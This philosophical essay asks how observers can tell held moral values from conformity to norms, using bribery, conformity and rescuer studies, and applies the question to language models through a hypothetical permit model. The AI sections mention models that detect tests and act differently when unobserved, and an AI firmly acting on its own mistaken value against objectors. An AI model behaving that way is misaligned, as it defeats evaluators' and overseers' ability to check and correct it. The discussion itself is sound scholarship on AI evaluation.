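All of this assumes that the inspector believes nobody can see her. If she thinks someone might find out, her expected loss from taking a bribe is the chance of discovery multiplied by what she would lose through disgrace. Suppose the bribe is 40. If she would lose 150, fear will make her refuse when she thinks the chance of discovery is above 27%. If she would lose 1,000, a chance above 4% is enough. A respected inspector with a pension to lose may therefore refuse every bribe in private out of fear alone.

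Laboratory experiments are especially prone to this problem because the sums are small and the participants know somebody is studying them. The receivers in Dana and colleagues' private game never learned about the gifts, but the experimenters did. In double-blind versions of the dictator game, where even the experimenters can't tell who gave what, people tend to give less. Researchers face a similar difficulty with language models that can detect tests.

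People who are alone may still be influenced by an imagined audience. Kelman's students held on to an attractive speaker's opinion in private as long as they had him in mind, and Gächter and colleagues found that people prone to shame were more likely to wait at the red light. An inspector offered a bribe in private may imagine how her dead mother would react, and an experimenter can't remove that influence by making sure no one is watching.

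This doesn't show that she lacks the value. She may dread her mother's reaction because she shares her mother's concern for the tenants, or because she still wants to be a good daughter. Sometimes an observer can learn more from what would satisfy her than from what she does. Suppose she finds a rotten staircase, stays late to write an anonymous report, and then learns that another inspector has already had it closed. She should be glad if she wanted the tenants to be safe, but she may be a little disappointed if she wanted to be the sort of person who saves them, in her mother's eyes or her own.

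## What people do when the norm changes or opposes them

A person may follow a norm even when she is alone because she imagines an audience, so making her invisible doesn't reveal what she would do without the norm. A second test keeps the audience but changes what it does or approves of. If the inspector keeps refusing bribes after her colleagues start taking them, her conduct shows norm-independence, meaning that it persists when the norm disappears or reverses. The same test applies to her judgement, since she might take bribes like everyone else and still think them wrong.

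### Preferences that depend on other people

This test is meant to detect what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), calls a conditional preference. On her account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to do so as long as they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect enough others to think that they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them. If a person came to believe that others no longer followed the rule, or no longer expected her to, she would no longer want to follow it.

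A moral rule, by contrast, demands unconditional commitment, at least in principle. Bicchieri thinks that other people obeying a moral rule, or expecting us to obey it, is not normally a good reason to do so. Whether a rule is social or moral depends on the attitude of the person who follows it. In her later chapter *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), she says that fairness may be a social norm for some people and a deeply held moral norm for others.

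People may not know whether they hold a moral value or are conforming to a norm. Bicchieri imagines someone who tells the truth almost automatically, and asks him whether he would continue if he realised that other people systematically lied. He has probably never considered this. He may decide that honesty would then be stupid, in which case his preference for honesty was conditional on other people's honesty all along.

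*Diagnosing Norms* also suggests listening to how people excuse themselves when they break a rule. Suppose the inspector takes a bribe and says everybody takes them. This suggests she felt bound to be honest only while others were. If she says instead that she needed the money for her son's operation, her excuse doesn't depend on what others do. But people also choose excuses they expect listeners to accept, and "everybody does it" is a common one.

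An unconditional preference isn't necessarily a moral one. People put up umbrellas when it rains whether or not their neighbours do, and Bicchieri treats habits and customs as unconditional for this reason. An inspector who has absorbed a rule might likewise refuse bribes in a corrupt office out of habit. A reversed norm can therefore distinguish her from a colleague who fears disapproval, but not from one who cares about the tenants. To tell the habitual inspector from the caring one, an observer would still have to see what each does in the condemned building, where the rule has lost its purpose.

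### When other people's conduct changes what is at stake

Someone who stops cooperating when others stop may still care about them. Bicchieri illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game of cooperating or cheating that Mieth and colleagues used. In her version, the two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Bicchieri describes four kinds of player by how they rank these outcomes. She considers two ways to distinguish them. One is to tell a player that her partner has cheated. The other is to tell her that her partner will have to do the opposite of whatever she does, so she must either cheat or be cheated.

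| Player | Outcomes from best to worst | Partner has cheated | Must cheat or be cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Cheating alone, both cooperating, both cheating, being cheated | Cheats | Cheats |
| Norm follower | Both cooperating, both cheating, cheating alone, being cheated | Cheats | Cheats |
| Benevolent | Both cooperating, both cheating, being cheated, cheating alone | Cheats | Accepts being cheated |
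| Altruistic | Being cheated, both cooperating, both cheating, cheating alone | Cooperates | Accepts being cheated |

The benevolent player and the norm follower both stop cooperating when they learn that their partner has cheated. An observer who used only this test would conclude that neither cared about their partner. The forced choice distinguishes them, because the benevolent player would rather lose than take advantage of someone. Bicchieri adds that this holds only if the loss isn't too large, and that a norm follower may also be benevolent.

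Some moral practices serve their purpose only if enough other people follow them. Someone who cares about fairness may wait in a queue but push forward once it breaks up, because waiting no longer gives anyone a fair turn. Bicchieri holds that the rules of justice are social norms because their value depends on most people following them. By her definition, the person in the queue is following a social norm. But that person may also care about fairness for its own sake and believe that it requires waiting only while others do.

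The test is therefore most informative when other people's behaviour doesn't affect the reason for the act. The inspector's case is a good test because the staircase is equally dangerous whether or not her colleagues take bribes.

### What others do and what they approve of

People often approve of one thing and do another, so an experimenter can separately change what people expect others to do and what they expect others to approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, did this with the dictator game. They led dictators to expect that others had been selfish or fair, or that others thought one ought to be selfish or fair. When the two expectations conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others did predicted their own choices, while their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for the first.

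This suggests that an office can become corrupt while everyone in it still condemns corruption. If the inspector's colleagues tell her that bribes are wrong but she sees them taking bribes, a conditional preference for honesty will probably weaken. If she still refuses bribes, that is fairly good evidence that her honesty doesn't depend on theirs. It would be weaker evidence if her colleagues had started to speak well of bribes but still refused them. However, keeping the money in a dictator game makes one anonymous stranger slightly poorer, and people may rely less on others' example when somebody could be killed.

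### Asking children to imagine a different rule

The psychologist Elliot Turiel turned this test into a question that small children can answer. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), he distinguishes moral rules from conventions partly by whether they depend on authority. An experimenter describes a child breaking a rule, for example by hitting somebody or calling a teacher by her first name, and asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children typically say that using the first name would be all right but hitting would not. In an earlier study by Donna Weston and Turiel, most children said it would be wrong to hit someone even at a school that permitted it, though they would accept a school that let children take their clothes off in the playground.

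Children also give different reasons for the two answers. They say that hitting is wrong because it hurts, and that using a teacher's first name is wrong because it's against the rules. Adults forbid both, so children seem to have learned more than a list of forbidden things. They also seem to understand that a rule against hitting has a purpose the teacher can't abolish.

The main criticism of Turiel is that people's answers don't divide neatly between harmful acts and conventions. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias described offensive but harmless acts to people in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, agreed that such acts hurt nobody but thought they were wrong even in places where they were customary. These people seem to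 have absorbed a local norm so thoroughly that it passes Turiel's test.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They asked whether it was all right for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor. Far more people accepted it when the story was set three centuries ago, when whipping was legal and common, than when it was set recently. The harm to the sailor was the same in both versions. Some participants may have been excusing the officer for not knowing better, but others apparently thought that custom or authority could make a harmful act acceptable.

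A child's answer to Turiel's question doesn't establish how she will act. She may sincerely say that hitting would be wrong in a school that permitted it, and still hit people once she got there. She may also be repeating what her parents taught her, that hitting is wrong whatever anyone else says. Turiel's question helps an observer learn how someone thinks about a norm, especially what she thinks it is for. To find out whether her conduct depends on the norm, the observer has to put her among people who disagree with it.

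### Standing against a majority

Solomon Asch's experiments, which Deutsch and Gerard later adapted, set students against a majority on a question of fact, the lengths of lines. In the basic version, when the majority answered wrongly, students gave the same answer about 37% of the time, but about a quarter of them never did. Asch then had students write their answers privately while the others still spoke aloud. Conformity fell by about two-thirds, so most of the students who had agreed aloud had probably not believed what they said. When Asch gave the student one partner who answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their level in the basic version. Many students were evidently willing to disagree with the majority as long as someone else did too.

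Asch interviewed the students afterwards and found that those who had resisted the majority differed. Some were confident in what they saw. Others were tense and doubted themselves, but felt that the task obliged them to report what they saw. The second group's behaviour looks more like a held value, because they acted out of a commitment to honest reporting when they weren't sure they were right.

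People may find it harder to resist a majority on a moral question, since they can't check the answer by looking. Chiara Lisciandra, Marie Postma-Nilsenová and Matteo Colombo adapted Asch's method for *Conformorality* (2013). Participants learned what other people thought, then judged stories in which someone broke a moral norm, a social norm or a norm of decency. Those opinions affected even their moral judgements, especially when the other people were more socially present. Participants also conformed more on some kinds of norm than on others.

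A participant who changes her moral judgement in a laboratory may be going along with the group only outwardly, or she may have taken the others' agreement as a reason to reconsider. The first is normative influence and the second is informational influence, and Asch's use of private answers suggests a way to tell them apart. If she returns to her first view when she can answer in private, she was only complying. If she keeps the new view, she may have learned something, or she may have lost confidence in a view she never held firmly.

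### Moral conviction and its limits

Linda Skitka developed a simple way to predict who will resist, which is to ask people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions. This differs from asking how strongly they feel, because someone can care a lot about a tax cut without considering it a moral matter. In *Identity is the Lens Through Which Moral Values Predict Action*, Johnson writes that earlier research links moral conviction to resistance to persuasion, behaviour, and whether people accept an authority's ruling as right and fair.

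Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka applied this measure to torture in *Opposing Torture* (2012). They recruited people who opposed torture and exposed them to a group that mostly supported it. Most participants became less opposed than they had said they were before, but those who had rated their opposition as a stronger moral conviction shifted less.

So a person's report that an issue is moral for her is some evidence about what she will do when others disagree, but weaker evidence about why. An inspector who has absorbed a rule against taking bribes could also sincerely say that her refusal reflects her core moral convictions. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, point out a similar problem with asking people how important a value is to them. People may call a value important because they find it attractive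 in itself, or because they have internalised what their society considers desirable.

Johnson also found that, among 1,244 adults who completed an online survey, those who identified more strongly with social groups tended to see more moral significance in everyday acts. In a nationally representative sample, people who moralised political issues were more likely to say that they had voted, but identification with a political party explained this relationship. These correlations suggest that a person can act on a moral conviction partly because people like her share it, though they don't show that the voters lacked convictions.

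A Swedish experiment raises a more basic doubt about self-reports. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions for *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). One item was whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. As a participant turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper came away from the form and reversed the meaning of two statements. Her marks stayed where they were, so she now appeared to hold the opposite views. The experimenters then asked her to read some of her answers aloud and explain them.

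Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer on at least one. Hall and colleagues use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a switched answer. It shows that people can fluently defend a moral position they did not hold five minutes earlier. The inspector may therefore invent her reasons as she speaks when asked why bribes are wrong, even though asking is often the easiest way to learn what she cares about.

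The experiment doesn't show that the participants had no moral values. Many of them may have trusted the form over their memory, since a mark in their own hand is usually good evidence of what they think. A reasonable person can also see both sides of some of the questions. A participant who wouldn't notice a reversed sentence about surveillance might notice at once if somebody asked her to spy on a neighbour. Hall and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer evidence of what people do, especially when they lose something by doing it.

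### When private attitudes and perceived norms part

People rarely know what others privately think, so a norm can outlast the attitudes that once supported it. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group privately dislikes a norm but sees everyone else following it and concludes that the others approve. *Diagnosing Norms* describes a UNICEF study of violence against children. In the median country, half of the caregivers who disapproved of corporal punishment still used it. They may have assumed that other parents approved, and feared that others would think them weak or uncaring if they didn't use it.

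The chapter also compares the prevalence of female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49 with their support for it. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5% had been cut and 11.1% supported the practice. In Sudan that year the figures were 89.3% and 23.7%, but in Chad in 2004 they were 44.9% and 49.4%. Bicchieri interprets these figures cautiously because the surveys asked women about their own attitudes, not about what they expected of others. The women in Burkina Faso might each have thought she was alone in her doubts, or they might have known one another's opinions and been unable to resist the pressure. Also, most women who have been cut were cut as girls because someone else decided it, so part of the gap may reflect a change of opinion between generations.

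A legal ruling can quickly change what people think others believe. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck report surveying Americans several times before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision establishing a right to same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people perceived more public support for same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. In an experiment before the decision, telling participants that a favourable ruling was likely produced much the same result.

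In Tankard and Paluck's study, people's attitudes toward same-sex marriage were independent of the perceived norm, at least over a few months. This was true of both opponents and supporters, so independence alone doesn't show who held a moral value and who had absorbed a rule from their parents or church. The study measured what people thought, and someone whose attitude stays the same may still talk differently at work once she believes most of her colleagues disagree with her.

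Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured behaviour as well. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), they recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Some 87% said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The researchers then told half of the men the true figure. Each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Among the men told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the men told the figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others.

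Most of the men had privately accepted that women should be allowed to work before they learned what the others thought. The information probably changed their conduct by reducing their fear of disapproval. In the terms of the earlier bribery example, a man may place some value v on his wife's freedom to work but expect to lose more than v in reputation if she does. Once he expects to lose less than v, he acts on the value he already had. By the simplest version of the test, the men would still count as conforming, because their conduct followed the perceived norm.

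The first man may have chosen the gift card without opposing women's work, and the second may have had reasons to sign up besides its popularity. When conduct changes with a norm, we learn that the norm was strong enough to affect it. The person may still have held a value of his own, though not strongly enough to act on it against the others.

### Respectable people in Nazi Europe

Most changes in a norm happen gradually and leave some room for dissent, but under Nazi rule, governments and many ordinary citizens came to treat persecution as normal and help for its victims as a crime. Respectable Germans adapted easily. From this, the philosopher Hannah Arendt concluded in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) and in lectures soon afterwards that their morality had turned out to be a set of mores, or customs, which they could exchange for another almost as easily as a people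 might change its table manners. They changed back just as quickly after the defeat in 1945.

Arendt was thinking mainly of friends and colleagues who had disturbed her by going along with the Nazi regime early, when they were in little danger, because its success impressed them. She thought the people who refused to take part were seldom those most attached to accepted standards, since people who are used to having a rule can readily accept a new one. The refusers asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and concluded that they couldn't. She therefore trusted doubters and sceptics more than people who held on to their values without examining them.

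Bicchieri suggests a different explanation in a note on concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers. She imagines someone committed to the sanctity of life who finds herself in a community where murder is an everyday event. This person would probably resist violence at first, then react to it, and finally commit it herself. Her guilt might give way to complacency. On this account, someone can hold a value and lose it, so her later conduct doesn't prove that she had only ever conformed.

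The two explanations predict different timing. A person whose values wear away should show signs of resistance or guilt for some time, while a conformer should change as soon as she sees what others now expect. The early adaptation that Arendt describes better fits her own explanation, that people were conforming. The second change, in 1945, is harder to interpret because a person who had suppressed her old values might also return to them quickly. Real remorse would be some evidence that she had suppressed them, although people had good reasons to appear remorseful after the war.

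Some people did act against the new norm at enormous risk. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews and 126 who hadn't. They sorted the rescuers by what first moved them to help. About 37% had responded mainly to another person's suffering, and 11% had acted mainly on principles such as justice. The other 52%, whom the Oliners call normocentric, had responded to the norms of a group that mattered to them, such as a church or a resistance network. Two-thirds of the rescuers had first helped because somebody asked them to.

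These figures count against treating defiance of a norm as proof of a held value. In the French village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, the Protestant pastor André Trocmé urged his congregation to shelter refugees. A villager who took in a Jewish family was defying the Vichy government and the Germans, but she was also doing what her pastor and many of her neighbours expected. If she had merely feared their contempt more than arrest, she might have done the same.

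Even so, it would be a mistake to classify half of the rescuers as conformers. A parishioner who hides a stranger for two years has to keep doing it when no one from her church is there, and discovery could mean death for her whole family. Her congregation's approval seems a small reward for that. Many rescuers had also stayed with a group whose demands were becoming dangerous when they could have left. A person's choice of group can reflect what she already values, as when Arpaly's Donna chooses an adviser because they both care about equality. To tell whether the parishioner was conforming, we would need to know whether she would have hidden the stranger even if her pastor had told her not to.

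In *The Heart of Altruism* (1996), Kristen Renwick Monroe compares people who rescued Jews from the Nazis with entrepreneurs, philanthropists and people who had saved somebody's life in an emergency. She found that neither expected rewards nor ties to a particular group explained the rescuers' actions well. The rescuers all saw themselves as bound to other people through a common humanity. Many found it odd to be asked why they had helped, and replied that they could have done nothing else. If they meant this, it suggests that some would have helped whatever their neighbours expected.

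Monroe interviewed a small number of people about events from roughly half a century earlier. By then the norm had reversed again. The public honoured rescuers, and a rescuer who spoke of humanity was saying what her listeners hoped to hear. The same is true to some extent of the Oliners' interviews. But whatever the rescuers said later, people who sheltered Jews against the wishes of almost everyone they knew could not have been doing it to fit in with them.

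### Contrarians, loyalists and learners

Some people dissent because they enjoy it, and they are so likely to dissent that even a few of them can considerably weaken dissent as evidence of a held value. Suppose that half of the inspectors in an office hold the value that taking bribes is wrong, and half merely conform. When the office turns corrupt, 60% of those who hold the value and 5% of the conformers still refuse bribes. A refusal then raises the probability that an inspector holds the value from 50% to 92%. Now suppose that contrarians, who like to do the opposite of what others do, replace some of the conformers and make up 5% of the office. If 90% of the contrarians refuse bribes, the probability after a refusal falls to 82%.

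An observer can identify contrarians by watching what they do when the majority is right. A student who only wanted to be different would have disagreed with Asch's majority even on the trials where it answered correctly. An inspector who refused bribes in the corrupt office but would start taking them if everybody else became honest is not independent of her colleagues in any useful sense, because their behavior still determines hers.

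Loyalty to another group is harder to detect, since that group may be far away. *Diagnosing Norms* describes a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years when he killed his daughter because he thought she had dishonoured the family. His Italian neighbours and co-workers would have been horrified, but he cared only about the honour code of his relatives and friends in his village. Bicchieri calls the people whose actions and opinions matter to someone's choice that person's reference network. The man would seem independent of social norms if we compared him only with the people around him, but he was following a norm that his reference network expected him to follow. Before treating the honest inspector's dissent as her own, we should ask whether she belongs to a church, a profession or a family that would think less of her for taking a bribe.

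Changing one's mind along with everyone else can also be a sign of learning. Suppose the inspector has always approved bedrooms without smoke alarms because her office does. After a fire, her colleagues begin to require alarms, and she follows them. It would be perverse to admire a colleague who kept approving bedrooms without alarms out of independence. Virginia Durr, too, first ate with a black student only because her college insisted on it, and she later spent decades opposing the norms of Alabama.

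One way to tell the learner from the conformer is to see what happens if the norm changes back. Suppose a new director finds alarms a nuisance and the inspector's colleagues stop asking for them, although nobody has produced evidence that the bedrooms have become safer. If the inspector understood what the fire showed, she has a reason to keep requiring alarms. If she was only following her colleagues, she will probably stop when they do. A learner who relied on their expertise without seeing the evidence herself might stop too, since she could reasonably assume they knew something she didn't, but she should at least want to know what it was.

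## Whether artificial agents can hold moral values

Suppose the city replaces its inspectors with a language model that looks at photographs and decides whether each staircase gets a permit. Developers train such a model to predict human-written text, then usually adjust it by rewarding answers that people prefer. A contractor tells the model that every other city passes staircases like his, and it still refuses the permit. We could ask, as we did about the inspector, whether the model cares about the tenants or only does what people expect. Unlike with the inspector, though, we may doubt that the model can care about anything.

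### Values without feelings

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Véliz thinks algorithms are like zombies in that they can do some of what moral agents do without feeling anything. In her view, nobody can understand what it is to hurt someone without having felt pain. She thinks an algorithm's "values" can at most be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. Without feeling, she argues, an algorithm can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons.

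On this view, the permit model wouldn't even conform out of fear of disapproval, since it would feel nothing when others disapproved. It could still treat other cities' permits as evidence, or follow a rule without understanding its point.

Véliz's step from pain to moral reasons is questionable, because some reasons for refusing a bribe, such as the unfairness of selling permits, have little to do with pain. Véliz could reply that unfairness matters only to beings who can mind it. That is plausible for people who are treated unfairly, but it doesn't follow that an agent must have feelings to treat them fairly.

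Her comparison also limits what we can infer from conduct. A perfect moral zombie would turn down bribes in secret, keep refusing them in a corrupt office, and skip the joists in the condemned building. If Véliz is right, it would hold no values despite showing every sign of holding them. These signs can help us distinguish holders from conformers among beings that are able to value things, but they can't establish that a being has that ability. We would need some other reason to think the permit model sentient, and Sekatskaya (2026) notes in *Against Coercion* that philosophers still disagree about whether computation alone could produce consciousness.

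### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) object to weapons that choose their own targets, partly on the grounds that moral judgement isn't a matter of applying a code, so a machine that applies one can't replace it. This objection has less force against language models, which learn from examples and don't work through a list of moral rules.

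Their other objection is that even a machine that always chose correctly wouldn't choose for the right reasons. They describe a racist who joins a just war to kill members of a group he hates, while obeying the laws of war. Most people would object to sending him, even if he shot exactly the same enemy soldiers as a conscientious comrade would have.

But the racist has a terrible motive, whereas on this view a machine has none. Tenants don't mind that a smoke alarm has no motive for protecting them. The argument is therefore a more convincing reason to deny machines moral credit than to avoid using them. It also assumes that nothing in a machine could function as beliefs and desires do in a person.

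Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, add that a moral agent must choose to let moral standards guide it. A robot that did so would share our values, while any other robot could only be aligned with them, in that its conduct and goals fitted them. They doubt that anyone can build a robot that shares our values. Choice seems too strong a requirement, though, because few people remember choosing their values, and many of the moral exemplars Colby and Damon interviewed said they had no choice about what to do.

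### Values as causes of conduct

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so something in a computer that did what a desire does in a person would be a desire. On this approach, a model holds a value, whether or not it feels anything, if some state inside it guides its conduct in the right way. For example, the state might make it look for dangers to tenants and refuse permits regardless of what other people expect.

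In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the usual training produces only an imitation of holding moral values. In his view, a system trained to earn a high score values the score rather than the moral content it was meant to measure. He compares such a system to a table that lists "2" as the answer to "1+1", whereas a calculator gets the same answer by doing arithmetic.

He infers motive from reward too quickly. Evolution favoured parents whose children survived to reproduce, yet parents want their children to be happy and seldom think about copies of their genes. Sekatskaya similarly objects that people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse what training rewards with the mechanism that training produces. Several motives could earn the permit model a high score, possibly including concern for the tenants.

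Spizzirri describes genuine moral capacity using the idea of guidance control, which he takes from Frankfurt and from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has guidance control when it can recognise the morally relevant features of a situation, react appropriately to moral reasons, respond differently if the reasons were different, and keep its values coherent across contexts.

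A well-trained conformer could do all of this. If the permit model had learned only to predict what most people would approve of, it would still notice rotten joists, because people object to them. It would refuse the permit when tenants are in danger and be less strict when the building is empty, because most people would do the same. Its values would be as coherent as public opinion, which is coherent enough on staircase safety. It would go wrong only where the public ignores or misjudges what is at stake.

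A model that answers new moral questions well may still be conforming to social norms, because it can work out what people would approve of in a new case. Spizzirri's comparison with a calculator, which can add numbers that appear in no table, supports only the narrower conclusion that good answers to new questions would be evidence that the model wasn't repeating memorised ones.

Sekatskaya argues that current models already show some "weak reasons-responsiveness", which requires only that in at least one possible situation an agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. She proposes this as one condition for being an agent, and an agent can meet it while still conforming to social norms. The inspector who fears her colleagues meets it, for example, because she would pass the staircase if the landlord repaired it.

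Spizzirri adds a stricter requirement, a "live connection to the normative domain", where the normative domain is the continuing human practice of moral discussion. The system would have to deal with people, learn from the real consequences of its acts, and be able to revise its moral concepts. He argues that current training methods don't provide this because they fix the goal and the concepts in advance. However, a woman with amnesia who can't form new memories can't revise her moral concepts much either, and she may still love her children and hate cruelty. So a live connection may help to maintain values without being necessary for holding them. Spizzirri acknowledges that he has no test for telling genuine responsiveness to reasons from a sophisticated simulation.

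### Three tests of internalisation

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes tests for whether a model has internalised a norm. He borrows from the sociologist Talcott Parsons the idea that someone has internalised a norm when conforming to it satisfies her own motives and doesn't just help her avoid a penalty. A model that had internalised a norm in a comparable way should resist messages that try to talk it out of the norm, behave consistently in contexts unlike those in its training, and respond differently to normative pressure than to arbitrary social pressure.

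People can internalise a norm without holding it as a value, so we should ask how different kinds of agent would do on these tests.

| Test | Holds the value | Has absorbed a rule | Follows whatever the group enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to break the norm | Resists, unless it learns of a good reason | Resists | Gives way if the group does |
| Unfamiliar contexts | Keeps the same concern, but acts differently where the stakes differ | Acts the same wherever the rule applies | Acts as each new group expects |
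| Normative and arbitrary pressure | Responds if the criticism is right | May ignore both | Responds mainly to normative pressure |

Testing whether an agent resists pressure helps to expose one that follows the group, but a stubborn rule-follower could score higher on this test than an agent that holds the value. If the contractor proves that the building is empty and due for demolition, the agent that holds the value has a reason to give way, and the rule-follower doesn't. Testing for consistency has the same weakness unless we measure whether the agent consistently protects the same thing.

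The comparison of normative and arbitrary pressure may even favour the conformer. Normative pressure, as Ruan uses the term, includes other agents' complaints that someone has broken a norm, and a conformer is the agent we would most expect to care about those. He cites an effect of this kind on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the difference accounts for less than 1% of the variation in responses.

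A more useful test would compare how the model responds to complaints with how it responds to reasons. Suppose a hundred other agents tell the permit model that refusing their clients' staircases is uncooperative, while one stranger sends measurements showing that a staircase is sound. A model that cares about the tenants should check the measurements and ignore the complaints.

Ruan's tests are better at ruling out internalisation than at confirming it. He accepts that if models failed all three, people would have to govern them entirely through outside sanctions, such as penalties for their owners.

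Spizzirri also hopes that researchers will be able to look inside a model for the states that guide it, which they can't do with an inspector. He suggests checking whether a model's internal circuits track morally relevant features or only features that happened to correlate with reward, though he says that current methods can't yet do this for the most advanced models. Finding a state that represented the tenants' danger wouldn't be enough, because a model that predicts approval also needs such a state. Researchers would have to show that this state still led the model to refuse the permit when it predicted that people would approve of granting it.

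### Training and upbringing

Some people would say that the permit model can't hold values because its developers put them there. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, contrasts how people learn with how language models do. People also absorb harmful customs and give in to their peers, but many philosophers credit them with an "ethical compass" that lets them break with their culture, and other people explain to them the reasons for acting well. He writes that language models learn from text and from feedback on what they do. But he also points out that a person's moral independence must itself come from physical causes.

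Sekatskaya would ask whether changes to an agent come from within. An agent develops freely when it revises itself in keeping with its own values and higher-order goals, whereas one that others alter directly is more like a victim of hypnosis. By this standard, a model's first training can't be free development because the model has no goals yet, though the same is true of a newborn child.

Mele's Beth is a closer comparison, since her dean had new values put into her overnight. If she holds those values, a developer's intervention doesn't prevent a model from holding values either, though it may affect how much credit the model deserves.

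Training makes the evidence that a model holds moral values harder to interpret. Parents teach a child to be honest and to explain why honesty matters, but they can't rehearse every answer with her, and she spends years among other people who want different things. Developers can train a model's conduct and its explanations together, on as many examples as they like. A model's explanation that a permit obtained by bribery is unfair to tenants is therefore weaker evidence of a held value than the same explanation from a child.

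The examples a model learns from may be ambiguous. Spizzirri observes that someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or social conformity, and that the record of her choice is the same in each case. A model that learns only from such records could reproduce the choice without information about the motive behind it.

### Teaching values or tracking norms

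At least one developer says it is trying to give its model values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its language model Claude, describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

In an earlier post, Anthropic said that human feedback had previously "implicitly determined" the values guiding a model. The company now gives reasons for its instructions, which it says makes the document "more likely to cultivate good values during training". The Decoder reports that Anthropic prefers broad principles because rigid rules can backfire. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might become more concerned with following rules than with helping people.

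Explaining a rule can help a learner care about more than the rule itself, but the learner may only memorise the explanation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values, and that an Anthropic employee then confirmed the document had been part of its training. The model had evidently learned the text, but this does not show that it holds those values, since people can also recite a creed without living by it.

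The Decoder reports that Anthropic also ranks safety above ethics for now, so Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight even for ethical reasons. If Claude defers to its overseers against its own moral judgement, it may simply be obeying them, or it may be acting on moral values it holds. A newly qualified surgeon, for example, may defer to a supervisor she thinks is wrong because she cares about the patient and knows that her own judgement is untested.

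Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, thinks it is a mistake to build a fixed set of values into AI systems. On her account, people live together by coordinating on what is acceptable. They do this through everything from complaints about who left the milk out to court rulings. What they accept keeps changing, as it did with masks during the Covid pandemic, and a written constitution means little without institutions to interpret it. She wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to enter any community and work out what it accepts, partly by noticing what its members punish.

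Hadfield gives the example of a worker who earns a dollar for each box he carries across a room. If there is a vase in his path, he walks around it, although his contract doesn't mention vases. A robot trained only to move boxes would knock it over. She explains that the man imagines having to pay for the vase, losing his job or getting a bad reputation. On that explanation, he conforms because he fears sanctions. But he may also just not want to break somebody's vase, in which case he would walk around it even if no one could find out who broke it.

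A system with only normative competence would conform very well to social norms. One corrupt office wouldn't necessarily mislead it, because the institutions Hadfield describes include the law. But under Nazi rule the law itself required persecution, and such a system would have learned to comply. Hadfield's lab also tests whether AI agents can detect "silly rules", which are arbitrary but help to hold a group together. An agent could detect these rules perfectly and still not recognize, as the children in Turiel's studies did, that a rule against hitting has a purpose that a rule about first names lacks.

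AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* presents the opposing view, that a machine both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. Those judgements could be wrong, however, and a model that firmly held a mistaken value would keep acting on it even if everyone around it objected. Hadfield's approach would be safer in that case, provided the objectors were right. She leaves open whether AI agents should take part in changing norms, and thinks people should decide this through their institutions.

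### Temptation and cost for a model

Researchers can look for some of the human signs of held values more easily in a model than in a person. They can show identical copies of a model the same staircase and vary only what the other inspectors do, which is impossible with a human inspector. This lets them sample the hypothetical situations that Pettit's idea of robustness requires. It is harder to test how a model acts when it believes it is unobserved, because some models can tell that they are being tested. Sacrifice is also hard to test, because a person's sacrifice is evidence of her values only if she wanted what she gave up, and a model may not want anything.

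*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes one way to construct a temptation. Each scenario contains a moral norm, an incentive to break it, and two to four possible actions. The text addresses the model as Dana, who may, for instance, have a bonus or her job at stake. A matching version keeps the same options but replaces the incentive with mundane details, so researchers can see whether the incentive changes the model's choice.

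A model can't spend a bonus, so it may give up nothing by keeping the norm when Dana would profit from breaking it. If the model breaks the norm, it may only be predicting what a tempted employee would do.

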